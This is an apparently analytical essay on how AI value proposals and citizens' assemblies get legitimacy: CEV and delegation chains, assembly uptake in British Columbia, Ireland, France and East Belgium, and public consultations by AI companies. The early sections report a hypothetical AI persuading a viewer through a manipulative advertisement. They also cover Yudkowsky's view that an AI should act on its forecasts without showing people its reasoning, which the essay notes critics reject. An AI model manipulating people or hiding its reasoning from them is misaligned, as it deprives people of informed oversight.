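Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to detect some kinds of drift. A brilliant marketer who wants the world to be full of paperclips might choose a ten-second advertisement so cleverly that a viewer decides five years later to devote her life to making paperclips. She can't see what happened, even in hindsight. But before watching, she had no preference about which advertisement she saw. If the AI compares futures in which she sees different advertisements, it will find that she dislikes the paperclip plan in nearly all of them. It can then distrust the one exception without knowing how the advertisement persuaded her.

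The test fails if most of the conditions compared lead to bad judgement. Suppose people slowly go mad in most kinds of air and stay sane only in the kind we breathe. A comparison of many atmospheres would then treat madness as normal. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give extra weight to conditions close to those in which humans have always lived. By that standard, the lone thinker of 2012, with unlimited time and an enormous computer, looks like a poor choice of judge.

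### Who sets the terms, and who can refuse

Before any of these deliberations could begin, even in a forecast, somebody would have to settle its terms.

| Proposal | Who starts | Conditions | When it stops | Can the living refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEV, 2004 | Everyone alive | More knowledge, faster thought, growth together | When wishes agree well enough, or fail to | Through an off switch, until the final launch |
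| Modelled person, 2012 | One person | Ample time and computing power | When she settles on a scoring rule | Only if she builds that into the rule |
| Delegation chain, 2021 | One person, or a group | Each person chooses the next one's | After a long run, of no stated length | Real people keep making decisions, but the AI acts on forecasts meanwhile |

Yudkowsky thinks that programmers deserve no more say than anyone else. To test this, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who want to avoid a terrible mistake, and asks what advice he would give them. Neither side could persuade the other to adopt its values, but each could advise the other to distrust its present opinions and include all of humanity. He also rejects giving wiser people more votes, because whoever defined wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy.

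Including everyone alive today still leaves others out. Yudkowsky would let the present population decide whether later rounds should include chimpanzees, which gives those left out no vote on their own inclusion. The delegation chain has a greater difficulty because it starts from a single person or group. Christiano and colleagues describe it for one person for simplicity, and say that it applies almost unchanged to a firm, a bureaucracy or a neighbourhood. This may be enough for an AI that affects only its owner, but if one company's AI became powerful enough to shape everyone's future, the same method would start from that company's preferences. A civic lottery could choose a fairer set of starting people, but their chains might lead to different judges, and somebody would then have to combine the verdicts.

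The conditions of reflection are not neutral either. A devout person might regard losing her faith after long study as corruption, while an atheist might call it learning. Yudkowsky's answer is to count only the desires that people would want the process to count. But a commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that struggles for status may make many people want to freeze their moral views. If the AI respected that wish, it could preserve the prejudices that indirect normativity was meant to correct, but if it overrode the wish, its designers would have decided how much people ought to reflect.

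A rule for when deliberation should stop raises similar problems. Even a sect can reach the point where further thought no longer changes its answer, which seems the natural place to stop. Yudkowsky would extrapolate until people's wishes agreed, and give up if they did not. This at least allows for failure, though designers who can adjust how far to extrapolate could keep trying until they liked the result. He would allow them about three attempts.

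As a last safeguard, Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. This would be a kind of ratification by one person. He has doubts about it, because even the best future would contain something that would horrify people today. Most Americans in 1800, including most abolitionists, would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. A referendum would give everyone a say, but voters would still have to judge a distant future, and the proposals exist because people can't do that well. Voters are better placed to decide who should start the process, under what conditions, and which near-term steps they will accept.

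Yudkowsky does not think the verdict would oblige anyone to agree with it. He writes that a CEV "has no moral authority", which fits Dworkin's view that hypothetical agreement binds nobody. But a powerful enough AI could carry out the verdict whether or not people felt obliged to accept it. Yudkowsky even thinks the AI should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, in case they stop developing their own philosophies. Critics like Lafont would find this unacceptable, because people would have to live with the results without seeing the reasons. Yudkowsky expects people to take over by direct vote once they are wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions, but the AI's own predictions would determine whether they had reached that point.

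The delegation chain is easier to defend here because it leaves most large questions to real people in the future who can decide for themselves. The remaining problem is what the AI does in the meantime, especially if nobody can undo it. Yudkowsky is more willing to listen to a no than to a yes, which suggests a rule for such cases. If the AI predicts that people would come to regret an action, it could delay the action until living people had considered the warning. If it predicts that they would come to approve of something they now reject, it should not go ahead on that basis. However, following this rule can also cause irreversible harm, since patients may die while the AI holds back a cure for their disease.

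## How conclusions reach governments and voters

A citizens' assembly cannot carry out its own conclusions. Ministers, legislators or voters decide what happens after it reports. Researchers use the term "uptake" for what the authorities do with the recommendations. Uptake depends partly on what those authorities agreed to before the members first met.

### Five routes

| Route | What the authorities commit to | Who can block a recommendation | Who answers for the result |
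|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Receiving the report | Any official whose help it needs, without giving a reason | The officials, if anyone notices |
| Duty to respond | Replying in public, with reasons for each refusal | The same officials, but they have to explain themselves | The officials who reply |
| Prior promise | Adopting the recommendations, or passing them on unchanged | Whoever made the promise, by breaking it, and anyone it did not bind | The person who promised |
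| Referendum | Putting a proposal to the voters | The voters, and before them whoever writes the question and sets the threshold | The voters jointly, so nobody in particular |
| Standing link to a legislature | Dealing with such bodies regularly, under a law | Legislators, who can refuse proposals, influence the topics or repeal the law | Legislators, at the next election |

Governments often combine these routes. A promise is much easier to keep when the body faces one question with two possible answers, as the Korean reactor panel did, than when it can recommend anything it likes.

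### British Columbia's two referendums

British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform had an unusually strong mandate. The provincial Liberal Party promised the assembly before winning the 2001 election, and the legislature unanimously approved the plan in April 2003. If the assembly recommended a new voting system, the government would put that system to a referendum, and no minister or committee could change it first.

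The members spent the first months of 2004 learning about voting systems, then held more than 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions. In October they chose the single transferable vote over a mixed proportional system by 123 votes to 31, and over the existing system by 142 to 11. They approved the final recommendation by 146 to 7.

Under the existing system, each district elected one member, the candidate with the most votes. The assembly's version of the single transferable vote, BC-STV, would have created larger districts with several members each, in which voters rank the candidates. To win a seat, a candidate needs a quota of

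votes cast / (seats + 1), rounded down, plus 1.

With 100,000 votes and three seats, the quota is 25,001, the smallest number of votes that no more than three candidates can reach. If 30,000 people rank the same candidate first, she has 4,999 more than she needs. Each of her ballots then passes to the voter's next choice with a value of 4,999 / 30,000, or about a sixth of a vote. When nobody else reaches the quota, the candidate in last place drops out and that candidate's ballots move to their next choices. A party with a little over a quarter of the vote can therefore win one of the three seats, whereas under the old system it might win nothing.

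For the referendum of May 2005, the government required the proposal to win 60% of the votes across the province and a majority in at least 48 of the 79 districts. It won a majority in 77 districts but only 57.69% of the votes, so the old system stayed. Four years earlier, the Liberals had won 77 of the 79 seats with almost exactly the same share of the vote.

A high threshold for changing election rules is defensible, since a party with a narrow majority might otherwise rewrite them to suit itself. But here the threshold let 42% of voters keep a system that no referendum had ever approved. The legislature set that threshold in advance, so it shares responsibility for the result with those who voted no.

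Because the result was so close, the government held a second referendum in May 2009. By then voters could see maps of the proposed districts, and both campaigns had public money. Support for essentially the same proposal fell nearly 19 points in four years, to 39.09%, with majorities in only 8 of what were now 85 districts.

### Ireland's successes and defeats

Only a referendum can change Ireland's constitution, and only parliament can call one. An assembly that wants an amendment therefore has to persuade politicians first and then voters.

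The first official body, the Convention on the Constitution, began work in 2012 with 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. Later assemblies had 99 citizens and a chair, with no politicians. The table compares members' support for several proposals with the results of the referendums that followed.

| Referendum | Support among members | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, 2015 | 79% | 62.1% |
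| Lower minimum age for presidents, 2015 | 50%, with 47% against | 26.9% |
| Letting parliament legalise abortion, 2018 | 64% for abortion without restriction as to reasons | 66.4% |
| Wider definition of the family, 2024 | Recommended in different words | 32.3% |
| New clause on care, 2024 | Recommended in different words | 26.1% |

The abortion figures come from votes on different questions. Assembly members voted on what the law should allow, while the public voted on whether to remove a constitutional ban. Between the two votes, a parliamentary committee reviewed the assembly's report, and the government published a plan to allow abortion on request up to 12 weeks, an earlier limit than many members had wanted. Voters who worried about how far the assembly would go could therefore consider a more cautious proposal from politicians they could vote out.

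In 2024 the government's changes may have done the opposite. An assembly on gender equality had recommended three changes to the constitution in 2021. One would have replaced a 1937 clause about a woman's "life within the home" with wording that obliged the state to take reasonable measures to support care, both in the home and in the wider community. The government weakened this duty to "strive to support" the care that family members give one another, and left out care in the wider community.

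Members also wanted the constitution to protect families that are not based on marriage. The government wrote that a family could rest on "other durable relationships", and opponents complained that nobody could say what these were. The third recommendation, an explicit guarantee of gender equality, was never put to voters.

The defeats therefore show little about what voters thought of the assembly's own proposals. Some disability campaigners opposed the care clause because it promised too little, and they might have supported the assembly's version. People who objected to removing the reference to mothers would probably have voted against either version. The assembly had disbanded almost three years before the votes. The taoiseach (prime minister), Leo Varadkar, accepted that the government had failed to persuade people.

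British Columbia's government had promised to put its assembly's proposal to voters unchanged, while Ireland's government could edit, delay or drop what its assemblies recommended. Editing lets lawyers correct bad drafting, but the government can then use the assembly's name to seek support for a text that its members never saw.

### France's promise

President Emmanuel Macron set up France's Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax. Its 150 members had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to a referendum or a vote in parliament, or to enact them directly by regulation.

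The members approved 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron accepted 146 of them and rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends. He was already filtering the proposals, but the larger difficulty was that a president could promise to send them to parliament unchanged, not that parliament would pass them unchanged. His government instead drafted its own bill, which dropped or weakened many of the proposals.

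One proposal was to end domestic flights where the train took less than four hours. The climate law of August 2021 banned them only where it took less than two and a half hours, which affected very few routes. Someone measuring uptake could count this proposal as adopted, partly adopted or rejected.

In spring 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up only 10% of the proposals as the members wrote them. Ministers spoke of more than 100, but they included measures they had adopted only in part or were still preparing. Both figures can be accurate, but only Reporterre's figure shows whether the government kept its promise to apply no filter.

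The members met again in February 2021 and rated the government's response. They gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their proposals into account, and 2.5 for how close its decisions would bring the country to the emissions target. The ratings had no legal effect, but they made it harder for ministers to claim that the members supported the bill.

A separate proposal would have added the protection of the climate and environment to the first article of the constitution. Macron offered a referendum on it, but both chambers of parliament had to agree on the same text first. The lower house approved wording under which France "guarantees" environmental protection. The Senate, which had promised the convention nothing, would accept only a weaker verb, and the government dropped the proposal in July 2021.

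### East Belgium's permanent system

The French members had to rely on one politician's word, but East Belgium, the German-speaking part of Belgium, put its commitments into law. It has about 77,000 inhabitants and its own parliament, which adopted a decree in February 2019 on a permanent "citizens' dialogue". Niessen and Reuchamps, who both belonged to the expert group that proposed the design, describe how the dialogue works in *Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens’ Assembly* (2019).

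1. A citizens' council of 24 people, all former assembly members, chooses a topic.
2. An assembly of 25 to 50 residents, drawn by lot, agrees on recommendations. If members cannot reach a consensus, a four-fifths majority can decide.
3. The assembly presents its recommendations to a parliamentary committee in public.
4. The committee and the responsible ministers reply at a second public session, and have to justify each refusal separately.
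5. Within a year, a third public session reviews what they have done. The citizens' council follows their progress in the meantime.

No step obliges parliament to agree. The decree makes silence difficult, which an ordinary advisory body cannot do.

In *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne*, Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps (2024) followed the 45 recommendations of the first two assemblies through this process and sorted the official replies as follows.

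| Reply | Care | Inclusive education | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Support with minor changes | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Support with major changes | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Already exists, but officials will improve or publicise it | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Already exists, no action needed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Refused | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The success rate is 18% if only full support counts, 58% if partial support counts too, and 71% if we add cases where officials agreed to improve something that already existed. Even 58% is generous, because it includes recommendations accepted with major changes, which could replace the original aim. For example, the care assembly wanted several kinds of nursing training that students could move between easily. Officials answered that East Belgium could not act without the country's other language communities, and that standards might fall. Instead, they offered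 easier entry for people who already had a vocational qualification in care.

Some of the refusals were avoidable. Gebauer and colleagues attended the assemblies' meetings and found that nobody had told the members what East Belgium had the power to do or which policies it already had. One drawback of the members' considerable independence from politicians was that they recommended things that were outside East Belgium's powers or already in place. The citizens' council later decided to give members an information booklet at the start. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that assemblies now also explain the reasons behind each recommendation, so that legislators can pursue its aim when the exact wording won't work. This should save some good ideas, but it also gives legislators more freedom to decide what the members meant.

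Support does not always lead to action, either. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for more direct democracy, reports that 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies had some effect. Seven came from the care assembly and 20 from the third assembly, on housing, which leaves 14 for inclusive education and digital skills together. Gebauer and colleagues had counted nine care recommendations and 17 on inclusive education with at least partial support. Unless the two counts use different standards, several supported recommendations had no effect.

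The housing assembly shows how long the process can take. It handed over 45 recommendations in February 2022, and a reform of housing law that drew on them passed in 2024. In a February 2026 report, the government acknowledged that some still awaited action. Although there have been several public sessions, Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing* notes that there is no official list of which recommendations the government has carried out fully and which only in part.

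The system has kept running. The sixth assembly, on emotional skills in schools, reported in November 2024, and the plenary dealt with the final report on 30 March 2026, according to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss III*. The seventh, on ageing, reported in November 2025. The Parliament's records show that committees discussed their response on 4 March 2026, so the seventh assembly's third public session is still to come.

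Parliament has also gained more influence over the assemblies' topics. Under the original decree, the citizens' council chose them all, although parties and the government could make suggestions. Velghe and colleagues report that at least one topic must now come from parliament's bureau, where every party sits. The council can choose from three proposals, according to the local broadcaster BRF. Legislators are more likely to use advice they asked for. But they could use their proposals to keep assemblies away from awkward subjects, though the council still picks the other topics.

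Brussels involves politicians even earlier. According to Niessen and Reuchamps, its parliament has been able to create committees of 15 legislators and 45 citizens drawn by lot since December 2019. The legislators can immediately point out that a proposal is illegal or already in force, but they can also steer the discussion. The region also runs a separate climate assembly. About 65 residents began its fourth round, on digital technology, in October 2026 and will give their recommendations to the regional government in February 2027 (Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*).

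Velghe and colleagues think the East Belgian decree protects its system from a change of government better than the arrangements in Brussels or Wallonia do. Other parliaments are interested in such systems. The Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies' *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (2025) compares eight of them in Europe as part of a feasibility study for a permanent national one.

### Which recommendations officials adopt

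Famous assemblies are a poor guide to what usually happens, because people study them for being unusual. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) sampled 39 local participation processes in three Spanish regions between 2007 and 2011. The sample included planning exercises, advisory councils and participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a town's budget, so most of the processes were not mini-publics. The study used documents and 162 interviews to trace what happened to 571 proposals.

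Local authorities had carried out 35% of the proposals in full by 2014. They had changed or partly carried out about half of the rest, and rejected or abandoned the other half. Only three of the 39 processes achieved nothing, and only four had every proposal carried out in full.

Whether a town adopted a proposal depended most on the proposal itself. The town's size, wealth and participatory tradition made no measurable difference. The table shows the chance of full adoption predicted by the researchers' statistical model.

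| Feature | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Governing politicians and responsible officials both fully support the proposal | 46% | 17% |
| The proposal challenges existing practice | 26% | 42% |
| It comes from participatory budgeting | 51% | 30% |

Cheap proposals and those with outside funding also did better, as did proposals from well-run processes with facilitators, outside consultants and good information. The success of participatory budgeting fits the comparison of routes, because the authority has already set the money aside and residents often monitor the spending.

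Official support may have had less influence than it appears to. The researchers interviewed people three to seven years after the events, and an official who had carried out a proposal might remember always having liked it. Font and colleagues also suspect that their sample missed some of the worst processes, which left no records. But the findings on cost and on conflict with existing policy also support the conclusion that authorities tend to adopt proposals they find easy or already want.

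A government can adopt most of a mini-public's recommendations even if the mini-public had very little influence. Jacquet and van der Does (2021), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, distinguish three questions that researchers ask about a mini-public: whether decisions match its recommendations, whether policy-makers considered them, and whether the mini-public changed how policy-making works. Counting adopted recommendations addresses only the first. If an assembly asks for a road repair that the council was going to make anyway, the repair counts as an adopted recommendation even though the assembly didn't cause it.

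East Belgium's best-known result, a ban on smartphones in schools, is also hard to attribute to its assemblies. Carnegie UK reports that an assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022, a later group argued for a total ban, and one took effect in 2025. But Belgium's French-speaking and Flemish communities brought in similar bans that year. The assemblies may have hastened the decision, or the government may have been following its neighbours.

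To measure an assembly's influence, researchers would have to record what officials planned before it met and then look for changes. The best evidence would be recommendations that officials disliked at first and later adopted. Font and colleagues' figures indicate that there are some, since a proposal without full official support still had a 17% chance of full adoption.

### Does a referendum supply consent?

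Ratification by the whole electorate seems to make up for a small body's lack of accountability. Landa and Pevnick, as summarised by Jacquet and van der Does, also fear that members might follow private interests or that the bureaucrats who organise the debates might manipulate them. With ratification, voters can reject the proposals of a biased or manipulated panel.

The opposite complaint is that a referendum returns the question to people who have not deliberated. Members of British Columbia's citizens' assembly spent most of a year studying voting systems, and 95% of them voted for the resulting proposal. In the referendum, 58% of voters backed it, though some of the public had scarcely heard of it. If deliberation improves judgement, it seems odd to let the less informed group overrule the better informed one.

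Deliberation may not fully explain the gap between 95% support among members and 58% among voters. The political scientists André Blais, Kenneth Carty and Patrick Fournier noted that members appeared dissatisfied with the existing system, while surveys found the public fairly content with it. If the volunteers wanted change from the start, the lottery did not remove that bias, and the referendum corrected it.

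Whether voters know about an assembly matters to both complaints. Fred Cutler and colleagues surveyed British Columbians during the 2005 campaign and found that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal, partly because they trusted its members as ordinary citizens. In Ireland, a 2018 exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ suggested that about two-thirds of voters had heard of the assembly on abortion. But about three-quarters said they had always known how they would vote, so the assembly probably had little effect on most of them. It may have mattered more to politicians, who had avoided the subject for years and could now see how a group of ordinary citizens had dealt with it.

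A fairly small number of followers can still decide a close vote. Suppose that the British Columbians who judged BC-STV for themselves had split evenly, and that everyone else voted yes only because the assembly recommended it. If *d* is the share of followers, the total in favour is

d + (1 − d) / 2.

A share of followers of about 15% would produce the actual result of 57.7%, and 20% would have reached the threshold. Lafont worries about these followers, but their number cannot be determined from the published result.

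The results elsewhere suggest that voters treat an assembly's support as one reason among several and do not follow it automatically. On the same day in 2015, Irish voters accepted the Convention's proposal on marriage and rejected its proposal on the age of presidents by almost three to one. In 2009, British Columbians rejected a proposal that most of them had supported in 2005, although the ballot named the assembly both times.

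A referendum does not give the public the deliberation that the assembly's members went through, and only those who vote yes consent to the proposal. But it gives opponents a fair chance to campaign and an equal vote, which they never had in the assembly. If the proposal passes, its authority comes from that vote, as in any other referendum, and the assembly has contributed by choosing and explaining a better question than politicians might have asked. If it fails, the members have not persuaded the voters, but they have not been overruled, because the decision was not theirs to make.

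Referendums work only for proposals that voters can answer with yes or no. France could not have held a separate referendum on each of the convention's 149 proposals, and a single vote on the whole package would have forced people to accept measures they disliked in order to get others. It might also have become a vote on Macron. The convention itself asked for referendums only on its constitutional proposals and on a new crime of ecocide. A legislature has to ratify long lists of recommendations, and requiring it to give its reasons publicly is more useful than a promise it cannot keep.

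Organisers can also help voters who have not deliberated. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a small panel drawn by lot studies a ballot measure, and the official voters' pamphlet prints the panel's findings and the best arguments on each side. Voters can use the panel's reasons without trusting its conclusion.

When a government rewrites an assembly's proposal, it could call the members back before the vote and publish their opinion of the new text. Irish voters in 2024 would then have known whether the members who had recommended a duty to support care thought a promise to "strive" to support it was good enough.

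## Assemblies that advise AI companies or speak for the world

Voters may punish a government that ignores a citizens' assembly, but an AI company that consults the public has only customers, investors and regulators to worry about. The company pays for the exercise, frames the question and decides what to adopt. Its choices then affect users in other countries, including some where it consulted nobody.

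The company can lend a panel some authority. Within the law, it may decide how its own product behaves, so it can promise to follow the panel's advice about that, much as Moon promised to follow the reactor panel. But people who accept a chatbot's terms of use have not agreed to let a panel govern them, and people who never use the chatbot may still lose work to it.

### Anthropic's public constitution

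In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles an AI should follow. Anthropic already trained its models on written principles it called a constitution, and wanted to see what the public would write instead.

The participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They can agree, disagree or pass, but they can't reply. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis also sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike, and in this case it found two. The organisers favoured statements that both groups supported, using a score that is roughly

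share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2.

Suppose 80% of the participants are in group 1. A statement with 90% support in that group and 30% in group 2 has 78% support overall but scores 0.27. A statement with 72% support in both groups is less popular overall but scores 0.52.

This keeps the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it also removes the questions that divide people. The final text left out both a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Cases where individual liberty and the common good conflict will still arise when people use a model, and the company that trains it will have to settle them in some other way.

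Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own principles. The two lists shared about half their ideas. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. The Yale political theorist Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. But Estlund's objection to rule by experts applies here too, since a better model doesn't show that these 1,000 Americans had a right to choose principles for users in India.

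The public's model remained an experiment. Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. In January 2026 it published a completely new constitution, so the public's 2023 text does not govern any current Claude model. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the new constitution, with input from the model itself and a few outside experts.

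Anthropic has also used an AI interviewer to consult far more people. Within a week in 2025, the interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them. The users never heard one another's answers, and the interviews left out everyone who doesn't use Claude.

### Meta's forums and OpenAI's surveys

Meta came closer to a real mini-public in 2022, when it worked with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, on a forum about bullying in virtual reality. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries talked in small groups online and answered surveys before and after. They supported letting platform owners use some form of video recording in members-only spaces to act against harassment.

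Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, dealt with generative AI, and Landemore says each had more than 1,000 participants. In the 2023 forum, which covered Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, most participants accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers if it told users. Landemore wants Meta to turn the forums into a permanent institution, but mentions no Meta product that changed because of them. Even if a Meta policy matched the participants' views, the company might have already planned it.

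OpenAI began by paying others to develop methods through its 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, which chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that its results fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. Also in 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,000 Americans for OpenAI. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Audrey Tang, then the minister, thought the survey's main message was that nobody wanted OpenAI to adjust one system for everyone behind closed doors.

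In August 2025 OpenAI tried an exercise more closely tied to its products, asking more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their rankings. It then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings and the Model Spec mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI drew up possible amendments, adopted some, and rejected or postponed others.

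This exercise had a clearer effect on a product than Meta's forums did, but OpenAI decided which disagreements mattered and can revise the document again at any time. It also involved no discussion. Of the three companies, only Meta had participants hear one another's reasons before giving a final answer. The exercises with a documented effect on a model's rules collected people's existing opinions, so they can't show what an informed public would want.

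### One hundred people for the whole world

The Global Assembly of 2021 was a body of 100 people that met online to discuss the climate and ecological crisis. No register of the world's population exists to draw names from, so an algorithm first picked 100 places at random, giving densely populated areas a better chance. Community organisations in each place then found local people who might take part, and the organisers selected members from these candidates so that the group would resemble the world's population.

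This method can reach a farmer who is not on any mailing list, but it depends on whom the local organisation approaches. The assembly was also very small for its purpose. Each member corresponded to about 79 million people, so a country of 40 million had roughly a 60% chance of having no member.

The organisers timed the assembly for COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. The assembly issued an interim statement on 30 October, the day before the conference opened, and a final declaration on 18 December, five weeks after it ended. The declaration endorsed the Paris Agreement on climate change and called for a human right to a clean environment and an international crime of ecocide. The United Nations supported the project, but no government had promised to adopt the declaration or even respond to it.

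A team led by Nicole Curato at the University of Canberra evaluated the assembly and found serious faults, though the evaluation was not fully independent because Canberra's centre for deliberative democracy had helped to set the assembly up. Speakers had to pause for interpreters, who often lacked time to convey stories and context, and the quality of interpretation varied from member to member. In their own report, the organisers acknowledged that English speakers had easier access to information. The evaluators also thought the framing might have steered members towards cutting emissions and away from adapting to a hotter climate, which may have favoured better-off people.

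AI translation could save time and money, but it works worst in languages with little written material online, whose speakers were already at a disadvantage. A good human interpreter can also explain why a remark matters where the speaker lives. The assembly showed that 100 people from very different places can produce a joint text, but it gave much less evidence that they can take part as equals or that anyone with power will respond.

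### A world assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore has argued for a global assembly on AI for several years. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) placed the idea in a long tradition of public participation that includes Swiss open-air assemblies and Indian village meetings. In early 2024 Landemore hoped the UN Summit of the Future would launch a permanent citizens' assembly that September, but it did not.

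The latest version concerns the race to build more powerful AI systems. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress on frontier AI and promised outside evaluators continuous access to the company's systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Eleven days later, Landemore and Tang (2026) argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that such promises cannot end the race, because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

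Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. A slowdown long enough to make AI safe is the stag, and a temporary lead is the hare. With invented numbers, one player's rewards might be:

| | The other player slows down | The other player races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 6 |

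If *p* is the chance that the other player slows down, slowing down is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 6, so slowing down makes sense only if *p* is above 60%. With more players, trust in each one has to be much higher. If each of five rivals has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That is just below the 60% needed, so the player would still race.

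On this view, nobody has to force the players, who need only enough assurance about one another. Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible. The evaluators could provide the verification, but the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply, an arrangement unlikely to satisfy a competitor, let alone a rival government. The witness would be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the AI companies and national governments.

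The argument depends on the rewards. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 6, because the winner gained a lasting advantage, each player would do better by racing whatever the other did, and no witness could change that. Landemore and Tang reply that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. But the people in charge have to believe this. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump's reason for rejecting a slowdown, that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the five polls it compares, 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, so voters may be able to put more pressure on the president than an assembly could.

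Members drawn by lot cannot inspect a model, so they would depend on the evaluators for facts. They could still decide how much risk is acceptable. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could set limits before an emergency, so that officials could act quickly within them, and that it could review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. This is a good answer to the complaint that assemblies are too slow for AI, at least for foreseen dangers.

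Membership could also be disputed. If seats followed population, an assembly of 100 would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. The US government might reject that division, and others might doubt that members living under an authoritarian government could speak freely. Giving the two countries equal numbers might reassure both governments, but it would make the assembly less representative of the world's population.

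### From a fast draft to a slow assembly

Landemore's August essay suggests that a global process could begin with companies using their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. People from different countries would then discuss and correct the draft online, with AI moderators. Local and national assemblies would follow, combined with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the result. If time ran out before the process was finished, there would at least be a draft.

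Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the result would not be enforceable in court, but campaigners could cite it and governments that ignored it would damage their reputations. Landemore suggests that those who refused could also lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. That might sway a country that has to import its computing power. It is a weaker threat to the United States, because a boycott of the best chips would matter only if the United States took part.

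Tang's own statements put more weight on governments and open inspection. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, argues that voluntary pledges fail because whoever stops first falls behind. Tang's model is the Montreal Protocol, which set a deadline for phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments negotiated that treaty and could pass laws to carry it out. A citizens' assembly that is independent of governments cannot pass laws, so it would eventually need their help.

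In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to vehicles that range from bicycles to rockets. Tang says translation should speed up because it is known to be safe, while computing power meant for poorly understood systems should go to safer uses. An assembly on the pace of AI would therefore have to decide which systems count as rockets, and its members would need a lot of technical help with that.

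### The campaign for a citizens' track

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to give ordinary people a place in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other interested groups. It wants the dialogue to draw on both community assemblies and global deliberation. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Iswe Foundation, which helped start the Global Assembly. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper, took part in events in Geneva and published recommendations for the next dialogue. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

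Connected by Data, a British organisation that acts as the campaign's interim secretariat, had been comparing designs for some time. Its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) outlines several that don't require one large assembly. For example, partners in many countries could hold local dialogues within a common framework and combine the findings, or an expert group could pay existing assemblies to consider AI. A standing climate assembly might then discuss the environmental effects of data centres.

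This plan is more modest than Landemore's and easier to start. A place in the dialogue would give citizens an official audience, which the Global Assembly lacked in 2021, but governments would not have to act on what they heard.

### Democracy-washing

Critics call a public consultation democracy-washing when a company uses it to make its own decision look democratic. They describe a company that chooses a harmless question, adopts the answers it likes and then says that the public has spoken. The charge has some support, since the companies kept control throughout and Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution without the public, even though its own experiment with public input had gone well.

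It is harder to show that the companies meant to mislead anyone. They described several of these projects as experiments, and when an organiser has promised nothing, a sincere experiment is hard to tell from a cosmetic one. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam use examples from the Obama administration and Singapore to warn that governments, too, can engage people online without giving them influence.

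Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, calls Anthropic's work promising but "nascent", and worries more about who owns the tools. An AI summary of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, for example, may reduce 200 people's fears for one immigrant neighbourhood to a vague line about community impact. A few private firms control these tools, and Weinberg compares this to privatising the machinery of elections.

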